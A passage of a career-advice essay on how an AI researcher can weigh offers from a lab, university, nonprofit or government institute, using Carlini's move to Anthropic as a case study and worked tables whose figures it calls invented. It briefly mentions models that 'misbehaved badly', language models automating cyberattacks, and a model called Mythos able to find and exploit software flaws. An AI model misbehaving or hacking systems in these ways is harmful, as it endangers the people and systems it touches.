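Finally, she should set a date to reconsider the job and write down what would make her leave. The condition should be specific, such as "If the lab has released fewer than two of my papers after two years, I'll apply elsewhere." A vague rule like "I'll go if things get bad" is much easier to talk herself out of, because things may get bad slowly. She can also ask her manager to go through the list of projects with her after 12 months, and should count it in the offer's favor if the manager puts the meeting in the calendar rather than saying "let's see how it goes".

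In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) describes writing if-then statements like this to keep his future self honest. His move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025 is an unusually well-documented example of choosing between employers.

Carlini blamed DeepMind's leadership for his trouble getting papers approved, but wrote that his colleagues and day-to-day managers were fantastic and had supported him in every way possible. An applicant who had asked only about her future manager would have heard good things and not learned about the trouble with approvals.

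He spent several months choosing between joining Anthropic, starting a security nonprofit and applying for a faculty position, though he considered the last only briefly. He had several potential funders for the nonprofit and had worked out much of the logistics. He chose Anthropic mainly because he thought he could do the most good in the near term by influencing the design of large models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising people, which takes up much of a professor's time. The Anthropic job was also easier to reverse. If it went badly, he could leave after two months and harm only himself, whereas he would have to stay at a nonprofit or university for two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time.

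A professor or the head of a nonprofit would normally have at least as much freedom to publish as a researcher at Anthropic, so that freedom can't have been why he chose Anthropic over the other two options. He seems to have needed enough freedom to do his work, and then chosen on other grounds.

To find out whether Anthropic offered that much, he spent well over 20 hours talking to people there, from the co-founders to junior researchers, and got consistent answers. It makes sense to ask at every level, because a rule that a founder calls light may feel heavy to the person who has to follow it. But everyone he spoke to had chosen to work at Anthropic, and he didn't mention speaking to anyone who had left. He also admitted to some special treatment, so his post doesn't necessarily describe the job a new graduate would get.

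He committed for only one year, after which he might stay, do independent research or join a university. He did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, but if it looked possible after a year, he would probably have to rethink his decision completely.

His work has changed since then. In November 2025 he wrote that he was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction, including the use of language models to automate cyberattacks. Two or three years earlier, he had spent almost all his time on narrower subjects, such as images altered to fool a classifier. He presented the change as his own choice. His example is a reason not to treat a three-year list of projects as fixed, since a researcher may choose to drop half of it.

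The same essay, based on a conference keynote, is modest evidence that he could still speak freely. In it he discussed job losses, surveillance and lawsuits over suicides, and disclosed that he would profit if language models succeeded. His examples of models that had already misbehaved badly came from OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, although he used an Anthropic model to show how good AI had become at finding software flaws.

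He also got the early access he had wanted, which a professor would have had to wait for. When Anthropic made its Mythos model available for internal review in February 2026, he tested it while attending a wedding in Bali, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. The model's abilities staggered him, and the company's own experts warned that it could hack the systems beneath most modern computing. Existing tests were little help in measuring these abilities because Mythos scored close to 100% on them, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Anthropic instead had it look for unknown flaws in fully patched software.

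Carlini was still at Anthropic after his year was up. Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026), from 24 April, covers his work there and mentions a recent conference talk in which he showed an earlier model finding and exploiting flaws in popular open-source projects. In June he was reportedly one of three Anthropic staff due to meet the Commerce Department during the dispute over Mythos and Fable (Willison, 2026). He does not seem to have published the result of his one-year review. He may have stayed because Anthropic kept its assurances, or because the work had become too interesting to leave.

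### Six projects at four employers

Suppose the medical-advice researcher has an offer from each kind of employer. She estimates the chance that each of her six projects will run into trouble over three years. The numbers in the table are invented, and each percentage applies only to projects that got past the problems in the rows above it.

| | Lab | University | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
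| Employer or funder redirects her | 30% | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| She lacks access to the model | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Someone refuses release | 25% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Paper is not out after three years | 15% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Expected public papers** | **2.5** | **2.8** | **3.1** | **2.0** |

At the lab, the chance that a project becomes a public paper is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.85, or about 42%. Six projects therefore produce 2.5 papers on average.

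The access figures come from her list of six projects. Two need an unreleased model, and she gives a university group a 10% chance of getting access for each. She therefore expects to lose 1.8 of the six projects, or 30%. If she dropped those two and planned four that used open models, the university's expected loss in the access row would be zero.

The nonprofit ranks first on papers, but a paper count leaves out the chance to improve a model before its release, which attracted Carlini to Anthropic. A finding can improve a model even if it is never published. To include that effect, the researcher counts all the projects she expects to finish, published or not. At the lab that is 6 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about four. If each has a 30% chance of changing a model before release, she can expect about 1.2 changes.

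She then has to decide how many papers one such change is worth to her. A new graduate who needs a public record might count it as a quarter of a paper, since her next employer may never hear of it. An established researcher with plenty of papers might count it as two.

| | Lab | University | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a finished project changes a model | 30% | 2% | 10% | 15% |
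| Expected changes before release | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| New graduate's total | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Established researcher's total | 4.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The graduate should choose the nonprofit and the established researcher should choose the lab, even though both have the same chances of success. The lab becomes the better choice once a change to a model is worth more than about 0.7 of a paper.

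The established researcher's result depends heavily on the 30% figure. If the lab acts on fewer than about 17% of finished projects, the nonprofit comes first for her too. She should ask the lab how many studies the team finished last year and how many of them changed a model before launch. Four out of 12 would support choosing the lab, while one out of 12 would count against it. With numbers this small, she should also ask what the changes were, because a manager may count a reworded warning as a change.

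The graduate should investigate the lab's refusal rate. The lab would rank first for her if it refused fewer than about 14% of finished papers instead of 25%. If assurances from the lab cut refusals to 5%, she would publish 3.2 papers there, slightly more than at the nonprofit, and the lab would rank first even if she ignored her influence on models. Someone with Carlini's bargaining power might get such assurances, but the graduate shouldn't count on them unless they are in her contract.

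Small differences in the totals are not meaningful. The lab and the university are practically tied for the graduate, and changing one guess by a percentage point could put either ahead. The calculation also counts all papers equally, though one good paper about an unreleased model may help her more than two about an old one.

Averages also don't show the risk of a very bad result, which matters most to the graduate. If each project succeeds or fails independently, she has about a 20% chance of leaving the lab with at most one paper, compared with 9% at the nonprofit. But projects often fail together. Suppose the government institute's 20% refusal rate comes from a one-in-five chance that politicians stop all its publications for all three years. She would still expect 2.0 papers on average, but her chance of having none would rise from about 9% to 23%.
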